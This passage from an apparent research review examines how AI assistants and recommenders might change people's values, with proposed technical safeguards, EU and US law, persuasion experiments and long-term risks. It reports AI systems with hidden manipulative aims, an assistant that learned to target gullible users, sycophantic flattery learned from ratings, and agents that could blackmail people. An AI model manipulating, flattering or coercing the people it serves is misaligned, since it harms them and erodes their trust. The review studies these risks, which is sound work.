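The ban on all influence also permitted only inaction in most of Carroll and colleagues' examples, because almost anything useful that a system does might alter what someone wants. They suggest that when no action is unambiguously good, designers might ask whether to build the system at all. That is a fair question about a companion app, but it is harder to apply to a search engine, which has to put something first and so has no obvious way of doing nothing.

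### Removing the incentive to change people

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes designing AI systems that earn no reward for affecting "delicate" parts of their environment, though they may still affect them. A part is delicate if designers can't easily say what it should be like and a system could easily do harm by acting on it. A person's political beliefs are one example.

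A path-specific objective rewards a system for clicks that a recommendation gets directly, but not for clicks it gets by changing the user's tastes. The designer draws a diagram of cause and effect to separate the two routes, then scores each action as if the user's tastes had developed as they would have under some default action. For example, a viewer might watch 74 minutes of gossip in a week but only 70 of cooking, because watching gossip gives her a taste for more of it. An ordinary system that maximizes viewing time over the week would show her gossip. If her tastes are held fixed at 8 minutes of gossip a night, gossip scores only 56 minutes, so the system shows cooking. The system can still respond if she later takes to gossip because of her friends.

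Farquhar and colleagues tested removing a system's incentive to influence users, using the news-feed simulation that Krueger and colleagues had built. Users' interests changed more slowly than with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. They still changed, because simulated users always became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations changed their interests somewhat. Removing the incentive therefore protects people only if the influence a system has without it is harmless, a condition Farquhar and colleagues call stability.

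They suggest that political beliefs might be fairly stable, since most people can think critically about influences from many directions. The later experiment on X gives some reason to doubt this, because switching on its algorithm changed people's attitudes even though the algorithm may have had no incentive to change anyone's politics. The method is also hard to apply. For plans longer than one step, no experiment on users can measure the quantity the system should maximise, so designers must rely on simulations or further assumptions.

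### Limits on the size and speed of change

Perhaps a system could influence people within limits. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose what they call bounded influence, which compares a person's expected preferences under the system with those under a baseline:

$$\Delta(t)=d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T}\Delta(t)\le B\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Delta(t)\le\delta_{\max}\ \text{ for all } t$$

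Here $\theta_t$ is the person's preferences at step $t$, $\pi$ is the system's policy, $\pi_0$ is the baseline policy and $d$ measures distance. $B$ is the limit on total influence, and Kanwal and Tran intend $\delta_{\max}$ to limit how fast people change.

The formula doesn't directly limit how fast a viewer's interests change, because $\delta_{\max}$ caps only their distance from the baseline. Suppose a viewer's interest in gossip would stay at 20 out of 100 under the baseline, and a regulator sets $\delta_{\max}$ at 5 and $B$, the budget for the sum of the weekly gaps, at 50. One feed raises her interest to 24 in the first week and holds it there through week twelve. The gap is always 4 and the total is 48, so the feed passes. Another feed raises her interest by half a point a week over the same period. Its total is only 39, but it fails because the gap reaches 5.5 in week eleven. To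 limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much the gap grows from one week to the next. The total also keeps growing after her interest stops changing, so the first feed would exceed the budget in week thirteen without having changed her any further.

Those faults look fixable. Choosing the baseline is harder, and Kanwal and Tran leave it open. They suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They also accept that a no-intervention baseline fails when a person is already on a harmful course, as in addiction, because the rule would then restrict helpful influence as tightly as harmful influence. A designer can't simply use the person's past preferences as the baseline either. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that systems tied to past preferences become steadily more misaligned as values change, and that sycophancy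 may hide the problem.

No published study has tested any of these proposals on real users' values, and all of them require a measure of preferences that platforms don't have.

### Showing people the influence

Designers who can't say which influences are legitimate can at least try to make influences visible. That would help people slow, stop or redirect a change in their values, as Ammann's condition requires. So far, though, warnings have not protected people from slanted writing aids, personality-matched advertisements or a chatbot selling sponsored books.

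Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, got a much better result with an interface that points out manipulation as it happens. They had 488 Americans ask a chatbot for advice on a subject they felt unsure about. The chatbot had a hidden, harmful aim, such as steering people who asked about managing money towards risky decisions. For about half of the participants, a notice after the third reply warned that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag marked each manipulative reply as emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Anyone who clicked the tag saw the manipulative phrase, the name of the tactic, how it might be affecting them and the motive it might serve.

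| | Without the interface | With the interface |
|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the chatbot's aim (0–100 scale) | 15.30 | 3.30 |
| Trust that the chatbot had good intentions (1–7) | 5.02 | 3.51 |
| Rating of its advice as biased (1–7) | 4.30 | 5.55 |

That is 78 per cent less movement. The interface's warnings may have worked better than earlier ones because they were specific. A "sponsored" or "AI-generated" label doesn't identify which sentence to distrust or why. Yet few participants confronted the chatbot. They carried on without resistance in 40 per cent of their messages and challenged its motives in fewer than 5 per cent.

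The interface could display the chatbot's tactics because the chatbot had to write down its plan before each reply, information an ordinary interface wouldn't have. When the researchers had a language model identify tactics from the text alone, its labels hardly agreed with those of two human annotators, who agreed only moderately with each other. Without a reliable detector, the method depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the manipulative system. Because every participant talked to a manipulative chatbot, the researchers couldn't test whether such an interface would make people distrust honest advice. They also measured participants' beliefs only right after the conversation, and did not measure their values.

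Controls can also give people a say in what a feed shows them, if they work. In 2022 Mozilla studied YouTube's controls with more than 20,000 volunteers. Asking YouTube to stop recommending a channel prevented 43 per cent of unwanted recommendations. Pressing "not interested" prevented only 11 per cent, though a viewer who pressed it would have had good reason to think it had redirected the feed.

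### The EU's ban on manipulation

The European Union's AI Act bans some manipulation outright. Article 5(1)(a), in the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, covers anyone who sells, supplies or uses an AI system in a way that meets all of these conditions:

1. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" ones.
2. Its objective or effect is to distort behaviour materially, by "appreciably impairing" people's ability to make an informed decision.
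3. It thereby causes someone to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person, another person or a group, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. Like (a), it requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but a regulator need not prove that the system used a manipulative technique or impaired a decision. An assistant that pushes payday loans on people in financial trouble fits (b) better than (a). The list does not include loneliness, grief or gullibility, so (b) might not protect the gullible 2 per cent of users whom Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to target.

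The first condition may be easier to meet than it sounds, because the ban applies even when nobody intended to manipulate, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The ban could therefore cover an assistant that learned from users' ratings to flatter them, although the developer could dispute this by pointing to the word "purposefully". Taylor Wessing's *Prohibited AI systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists exceptions for common, lawful business practices and for legitimate medical or psychological treatment.

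The table applies the conditions to two cases in which people's values might change. One is a feed like the one on X, and the other is an assistant that flatters people who ask about their quarrels.

| Condition | Feed that slowly shifts priorities | Flattering assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Technique | Doubtful, since users know that software ranks the feed, though not which way it leans | Arguable, since praise can pass for an honest opinion |
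| Material distortion of behaviour | Hard to show, because ranking crime above inflation isn't behaviour | Easier, because people become less willing to apologise |
| A decision they would not have taken | Requires a particular decision, such as a vote, and evidence of what the person would have done without the feed | Clear if someone leaves a partner because of the advice, unclear if they carry on as before |
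| Significant harm | None that is obvious to the user | Plausible if a marriage ends, doubtful for one lost friend |

Both cases show a gap in the law, which requires a bad decision even though a person's values can change for years before the change shows in any single decision. Alice would be difficult to protect because she keeps eating as she always has. Her illness might count as significant harm, but her lawyer would have to argue that her failure to change was a decision the assistant caused. The Act also requires harm, and its preamble accepts that harm can build up over time, which helps with slow influence. But a court may not recognise any harm to a person who has come to care less about friendship, even if the process that changed them was illegitimate by Ammann's test.

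*EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act* puts much of the responsibility for preventing harmful manipulation on developers. The Commission expects providers of general-purpose chatbots to take proportionate steps before release, such as safer design, restrictions on use and user controls. Developers may experiment with manipulative techniques during research, but this exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions. A practice that the Act doesn't prohibit can still break consumer or data protection law.

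The ban took effect on 2 February 2025. According to *Chapter II*, a guide to this part of the Act, fines can reach €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, and neither consent nor safeguards can make a banned practice lawful. Another guide, *EU AI Act prohibited practices*, lists ten banned practices, including two that an amending law bans from 2 December 2026. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that authorities must assess each case individually and that the Commission's guidelines don't bind them. Regulators and, ultimately, the courts will therefore decide how much distortion is "material" and how much harm is "significant".

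### Feeds and companion chatbots

Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and any options for changing them. Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer at least one version of the feed that doesn't rely on profiling the user. These largest platforms must also assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to civic debate, minors and mental well-being. In February 2026 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design, including its highly personalised recommender, broke the Act.

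These rules apply without proof that a particular user made a harmful decision, so they are better suited to addressing slow influence than Article 5 is. The right to a feed without profiling may achieve less than lawmakers hoped, because a chronological feed still shows posts from accounts that an algorithm led people to follow. The Act's provision giving researchers access to platform data could matter more in the long run, because it might let them study changes that no user can see.

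American rules on companion chatbots come mainly from the states. New York's law took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both require operators to disclose that the companion is an AI and to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. New York requires operators to remind users that the companion is an AI at least every three hours of continuous use. California requires these reminders for users the operator knows to be minors, along with a suggestion to take a break. An early version of California's bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people coming back, but legislators removed that part. The Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies in September 2025 to explain how they test their companions and make money from engagement.

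Reminding users that an AI companion is a machine prevents one kind of deception but does little about attachment, since most users already know. Tomaino's debates suggest the reminder could even backfire. The emotional appeals that some apps make when users try to leave are a better target for regulation, because banning them doesn't require deciding which attachments are healthy.

### What developers promise and how they test it

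Developers' own rules go further than the law in some respects. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, says that an assistant must not steer users towards an agenda of its own through psychological manipulation or by concealing relevant facts. Anthropic's constitution of January 2026 tells Claude not to exploit psychological weaknesses or bypass people's reasoning. As a rule of thumb, it says Claude should suspect manipulation if it would be uncomfortable disclosing its influence or would expect the person to be upset on learning of it. Crisp made nearly the same point about advertising in 1987. The rule would identify most covert selling, but it might miss cases in which the person would not be upset.

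Training only partly makes models follow such rules. Companies' safety frameworks, which commit them to extra precautions once a model becomes dangerous enough, cover only much more severe risks. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks its framework tracks and left it to the Model Spec and to limits on political use. That September, Google DeepMind added a threshold to its own framework for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically in high-stakes settings, with severe harm at scale. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which both companies signed in 2025, also lists harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. It covers distorted beliefs as well as behaviour, but concentrates on large populations and powerful decision-makers. An assistant that made each of its users slightly more materialistic over five years might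 not qualify as a risk under the frameworks or the code.

The tests mostly measure short-term persuasion. In 2024 OpenAI compared its models' arguments with people's replies on r/ChangeMyView, and had a model play a con artist trying to talk another model into handing over money. The second test is weak evidence about whether a model could fool people. Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments with more than 10,000 people in Britain, the United States and India. It measured how often a model used manipulative tactics and, separately, how much the model changed what people believed and did. More frequent use of the tactics did not consistently predict larger changes. A developer who only counts manipulative phrases in transcripts could therefore pass a model that influences people a great deal.

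## How the risk could grow as systems improve and spread

Assistants that have little effect on people's values today might have more later. They could become more persuasive, remember more about each person, make more decisions on people's behalf, or talk to more people. The evidence on these possibilities is uneven, and some of them partly offset one another.

### Larger and better-trained models

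Larger models persuade people more, but the gains shrink as models grow. *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion* (2024) compared written messages from models of different sizes. The leading models were barely more persuasive than models a tenth of their size, and their remaining advantage may have come only from writing coherently and staying on topic. The researchers estimated that the persuasive effect of such messages has a ceiling of about 12 percentage points, but thought models trained specifically to persuade might exceed it.

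Models have since slightly exceeded that figure in conversation. In the first two debating experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI systems moved people's views by an average of 13.9 points. This doesn't refute the earlier estimate, because the issues and format were different. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* also found that gains slow with size. Each tenfold increase in a model's scale added about 1.6 points, so 100 times the computing power would add about 3.2. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) cite a similar figure of 1.8 points per tenfold increase in the second *International AI Safety Report*. Developers may gain more persuasive power from how they train a model after its initial training.

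Human reading speed may also set a limit. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, persuasiveness rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of checkable claims. The AI gained 4.2 points when it could make about 37 claims per conversation instead of 12. If the pattern held, another 4 points would take more than 110 claims, and few people would read that many. Dense information may also be less effective at producing political action than at changing attitudes, a finding Hackenburg and colleagues attribute to *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*.

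So single conversations with AI systems will probably become more persuasive only gradually, unless developers find a better method than adding facts. These experiments can't show whether newer models are also getting better at slower kinds of influence, such as choosing the right week to raise a subject.

### Assistants that remember

An assistant that remembers past conversations could learn which arguments persuade a particular person. Suppose a woman mentions in March that her father thinks she gives up too easily. In September, when she is wondering whether to leave a demanding job, the assistant could remind her of that remark. It might do so to help her think, or because such reminders have kept her talking before.

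So far, the evidence that personal knowledge makes persuasion more effective is mixed. Bengio and colleagues report gains of about 3 points in some studies and little or nothing in others. But experiments on personalisation have mostly given models a few facts about a person's background and opinions, much less than an assistant could learn in two years. Bengio and colleagues also report that people who talk to AI systems for longer, and about more personal things, tend to find them more persuasive. This could be because the systems know them better, or because people who already trust an assistant confide in it more.

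Memory also has benefits. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that training on average ratings serves minorities badly. If 60 per cent of raters like direct answers and 40 per cent want caveats, everyone gets direct answers. Models also tend to describe a Western wedding when someone asks what a wedding looks like. A model that adapted to each user could avoid both problems. Gârbacea concedes that personalisation could trap people in filter bubbles, lock in their values or help a system manipulate them, but thinks developers can manage these risks by keeping some safety rules the same for everyone.

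If she is right, personalisation would make it less likely that one model pushes everyone the same way. It would also let a badly trained model treat people differently, as Williams and colleagues' assistant did when it picked out the vulnerable 2 per cent.

### Choices that people hand over

An agent is an AI system that acts for someone, for instance by researching products, buying them or writing to other people. Bengio and colleagues think agents may pose a greater risk of manipulation because they can do more than talk. An agent could also send its target presents or blackmail them.

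Agents might also change people's values without manipulating them. A man who chooses his sister's birthday present has to think about what she enjoys and how much the day matters to him. If an agent orders the present, it guesses both from his past purchases, and he may not think about his sister at all. Ammann argued that people form new values partly by facing situations they have no view on, and an agent would handle many of those situations for them. Callard's aspiring music lover persists with difficult pieces on a hunch, and an agent that chose music to suit her existing taste would hinder her.

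One experiment shows that people can act on an AI assistant's advice without learning much from it. *What Would Jeeves Do?* (Gorodnichenko and Heil, 2026) surveyed about 4,000 Americans in July 2026 and randomly gave some of them up to five minutes with an AI assistant to discuss inflation and their finances. Most asked about their household budgets, and the assistant generally told them to cut back. The advice changed how people's expectations of inflation affected their planned and actual spending. But it left their uncertainty, understanding of economic concepts and explanations of inflation largely unchanged.

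That may be a good outcome for someone who expects higher prices and doesn't know what to do about them. It was also a change in behaviour, and the participants still made their own decisions. People might mainly hand over the choices they find dull, leaving more time for the ones they care about. No experiment described here has followed people over a long period while an agent chose for them, so the effect on their values is still a guess.

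### One model, many users

The budgeting advice also shows why it matters how many people a system reaches. Spending less may suit one worried household, but if millions of households got the same advice in the same month, shops would lose sales and some workers would lose their jobs.

Several studies have found that language models make people's writing more alike. In 2024 Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser asked people to write very short stories and let some of them take ideas from GPT-4. Readers thought the stories with AI ideas were better, but those stories resembled one another more. In 2025 Dhruv Agarwal, Mor Naaman and Aditya Vashistha found that AI suggestions moved Indian participants' writing towards Western styles, even when they wrote about their own culture. The effect may extend to speech, since Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found that words ChatGPT uses unusually often, such as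 "delve", became more common in academic talks on YouTube after its release.

Picking up the word "delve" doesn't change what a speaker cares about. An experiment by Vishakh Padmakumar and He He gives another reason for caution. Essays became more alike when people wrote them with InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, but not when they used the base GPT-3 model. The similarity came mainly from the text InstructGPT contributed, and the sentences people wrote themselves stayed as varied as before.

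Narrower writing could still affect people later, because others read it and developers train new models on it. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Tianyi Qiu and co-authors, 2025) describes a loop in which models learn people's beliefs, repeat them back with more confidence, and then learn from the strengthened beliefs. In the paper's simulations, this loop entrenched beliefs. The paper also reports sudden, lasting drops in the diversity of what users wrote about in real conversations with GPT models after new versions came out. That fits the hypothesis, but a new version can also change who uses a model and what for, so the drops don't establish that anyone's values narrowed.

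### Assistants that hold people to their past

An assistant could also slow down changes in people's values while faithfully serving the values they have. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, from July 2026, Nenad Tomašev, Matija Franklin and Simon Osindero of Google DeepMind simulated 1,000 people who each had a personal assistant. At every step, a person's values change for four reasons:

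- They drift slightly at random, as the person explores.
- They move towards the average values of the people around them.
- They move towards whatever values would serve the person best in current conditions, as the person learns from experience.
- They move towards the assistant's model of the person's values.

The assistant then moves its model part of the way towards the person's present values. If those values are changing, the model is always somewhat out of date, and the assistant pulls the person back towards their earlier values.

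The main result is that people's values trail further behind changing conditions as the assistant's pull gets stronger. For one person without social influences, in conditions that change steadily, the lag in steps is

$$\text{lag}=\frac{\alpha+\lambda}{\lambda\,w}$$

where $\alpha$ is the strength of the assistant's pull, $\lambda$ is the fraction of the gap the assistant's model closes at each step, and $w$ is how strongly the person learns from experience. The table uses the simulation's standard value for $w$, 0.05.

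| Assistant's pull ($\alpha$) | Speed of updating ($\lambda$) | Lag in steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 120 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 40 |

Faster updating therefore undoes much of the harm, although Tomašev and colleagues warn that a model that adjusts too quickly may swing back and forth. Delegation makes the lag worse. The assistant's model trails the person's values by $1/\lambda$ steps, or ten in the standard set-up, so any task the assistant carries out alone reflects values the person has already begun to move away from.

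After a sudden, large change in conditions, simulated people recovered quickly if their assistants pulled weakly on their values, but stayed badly adapted if the pull was strong. Simulated people give up an assistant when it no longer matches them, but these people kept theirs because both were out of date in the same way. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap, and they find that sycophancy makes it harder to escape. If institutions also follow what people value, the lag slows them down too.

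This result depends heavily on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past values. Nobody has measured how strong that pull is in real users, and it could be close to zero. The simulation also treats one set of values as best for each group's conditions, so someone who refused to adapt to an unjust society would count as maladapted. Tomašev and colleagues accept that such resistance can be a moral necessity. The simulation still describes precisely how assistants might block legitimate value change, as Charlie's therapy chatbot did.

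Assistants that tie each person to their own past don't by themselves make people more alike. But in an extension of the simulation, developers gave every assistant the same values, which made different groups more alike even when the groups had little social contact.

### Culture that depends less on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run them. It argues that this protection weakens as AI systems take over the work, even if no system ever seizes power.

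The argument, applied to culture, is that human needs act as a rough filter on which ideas survive, and AI could weaken that filter. People invent stories, habits and moral ideas, pass them on, and drop many that don't suit them. An idea that badly harms its followers tends to lose them. If AI systems write more of the stories, decide which ones people see and produce more material for one another, what spreads will depend more on what those systems favour and what earns money. Culture could then drift away from what people value. People might not object, because the same culture would be shaping their values. They also couldn't easily correct the drift by voting or changing what they buy, because culture influences both.

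This explains how values could change illegitimately without a manipulator, and why testing one app with one user might not reveal a problem. But the human filter has never been reliable, since people kept up duelling and foot-binding for centuries. Companies also still need human customers, so people keep some influence over the parts of culture they pay for. Kulveit and his co-authors describe a possible process but don't measure whether it has begun. The studies of AI-assisted writing are relevant early evidence, but they concern style far more than values.

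### When small shifts add up

Whether small effects matter across a population depends on whether they last and push opinion in the same direction. In an eight-week experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, a covert chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations. Suppose an assistant had that effect on 100 million users every eight weeks for five years, on a question that now divides them evenly.

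| Assumption | Average shift after five years | Users on the favoured side |
|---|---|---|
| Every shift goes the same way and lasts | 1.1 standard deviations | 86 million |
| Every shift goes the same way, but 30% of the total fades every eight weeks | 0.11 standard deviations | 54.5 million |
| Shifts last, but half the users move each way | 0 | 50 million |

The fading in the second row roughly matches Hackenburg and colleagues' follow-up, in which about 15 per cent of the AI's effect remained after about ten months. If the effect keeps fading steadily, the total soon levels off. But if that 15 per cent never faded, it alone would add up to 0.16 standard deviations in five years and would keep growing. Researchers can't tell which would happen from experiments that stop after one conversation.

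The outcome in the third row would also be harmful, because the two halves of the population would have moved far apart. In the actual experiment, the chatbot argued against each person's existing view, so across a divided public it would have brought opinions closer together. The outcome in the first row would require assistants to share a slant on the question and users to keep raising it. These figures are also for opinion on a policy, and a value may be harder to change.

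### The case for doubt

Simon argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. A campaign can generate a million arguments for very little money, but it still has to get voters to read them. He cites an estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. That is a useful saving, but far from the near-free persuasion some people fear.

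People also resist changing their minds about things that matter to them. In the experiments where AI beat champion debaters, the debaters had picked the issues they expected to argue most persuasively, so the results may have little bearing on someone's religion or loyalty to their family. Being wrong also has worse consequences in daily life than in a paid survey, as Bengio and colleagues point out. And someone who hears one view from an assistant may hear others from a spouse, a newspaper and a colleague. Costello and colleagues found that a later correction could reverse false beliefs that an AI had encouraged.

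Tadepalli points out that every campaign and intelligence agency can already use these systems. If AI were transforming persuasion, there should be signs of it by now, but Tadepalli found none. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the predicted outsized effects on the 2024 elections did not happen and that traditional sources of influence mattered more. Bengio and colleagues report that only about 1 per cent of the content flagged as misleading on social media was classified as AI-generated. Earlier warnings about subliminal advertising and Cambridge Analytica also went far beyond what anyone could demonstrate.

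This is a strong case against the idea that chatbots will soon swing elections at will, but it is less convincing about assistants and values. Campaigns struggle to get people's attention, whereas a woman who asks an assistant whether to leave her husband is already paying attention. Competition between sources corrects one source's slant, but does less to correct a slant that all the popular assistants share. People may not always resist much, since Tomaino's participants argued back less when they thought they faced an AI, though only on minor matters. In one study that Bengio and colleagues summarise, a three-exchange conversation lowered belief by 16.5 points in conspiracy theories that people considered important, and the effect persisted two months later.

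Election results would also be a poor way to detect a slow change in how much people care about friendship or money. That weakens the sceptics' evidence, but it doesn't support the opposing view.

### Observations that would favour each side

Better evidence would come from experiments lasting a year or more, in which researchers randomly assign people assistants or assistant features and later test them when they aren't using the assistant. Random assignment matters because people who already think alike may choose the same assistant.

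| Question | Would suggest a growing risk | Would support the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Do repeated conversations have a larger effect than one? | The shift keeps growing for months and remains a year after the conversations stop | It levels off within weeks and then fades |
| Does memory make an assistant more influential? | People whose assistants remember them change more than people whose assistants don't | Both groups change by about the same amount |
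| Does delegation weaken people's own values? | People who take back their choices struggle to say what matters to them, or simply repeat the agent's choices | They choose much as similar people who never used an agent do |
| Do shared assistants make people's values more alike? | Users of the same assistant converge on questions they never discussed with it | Only their wording converges, and only while they are using it |
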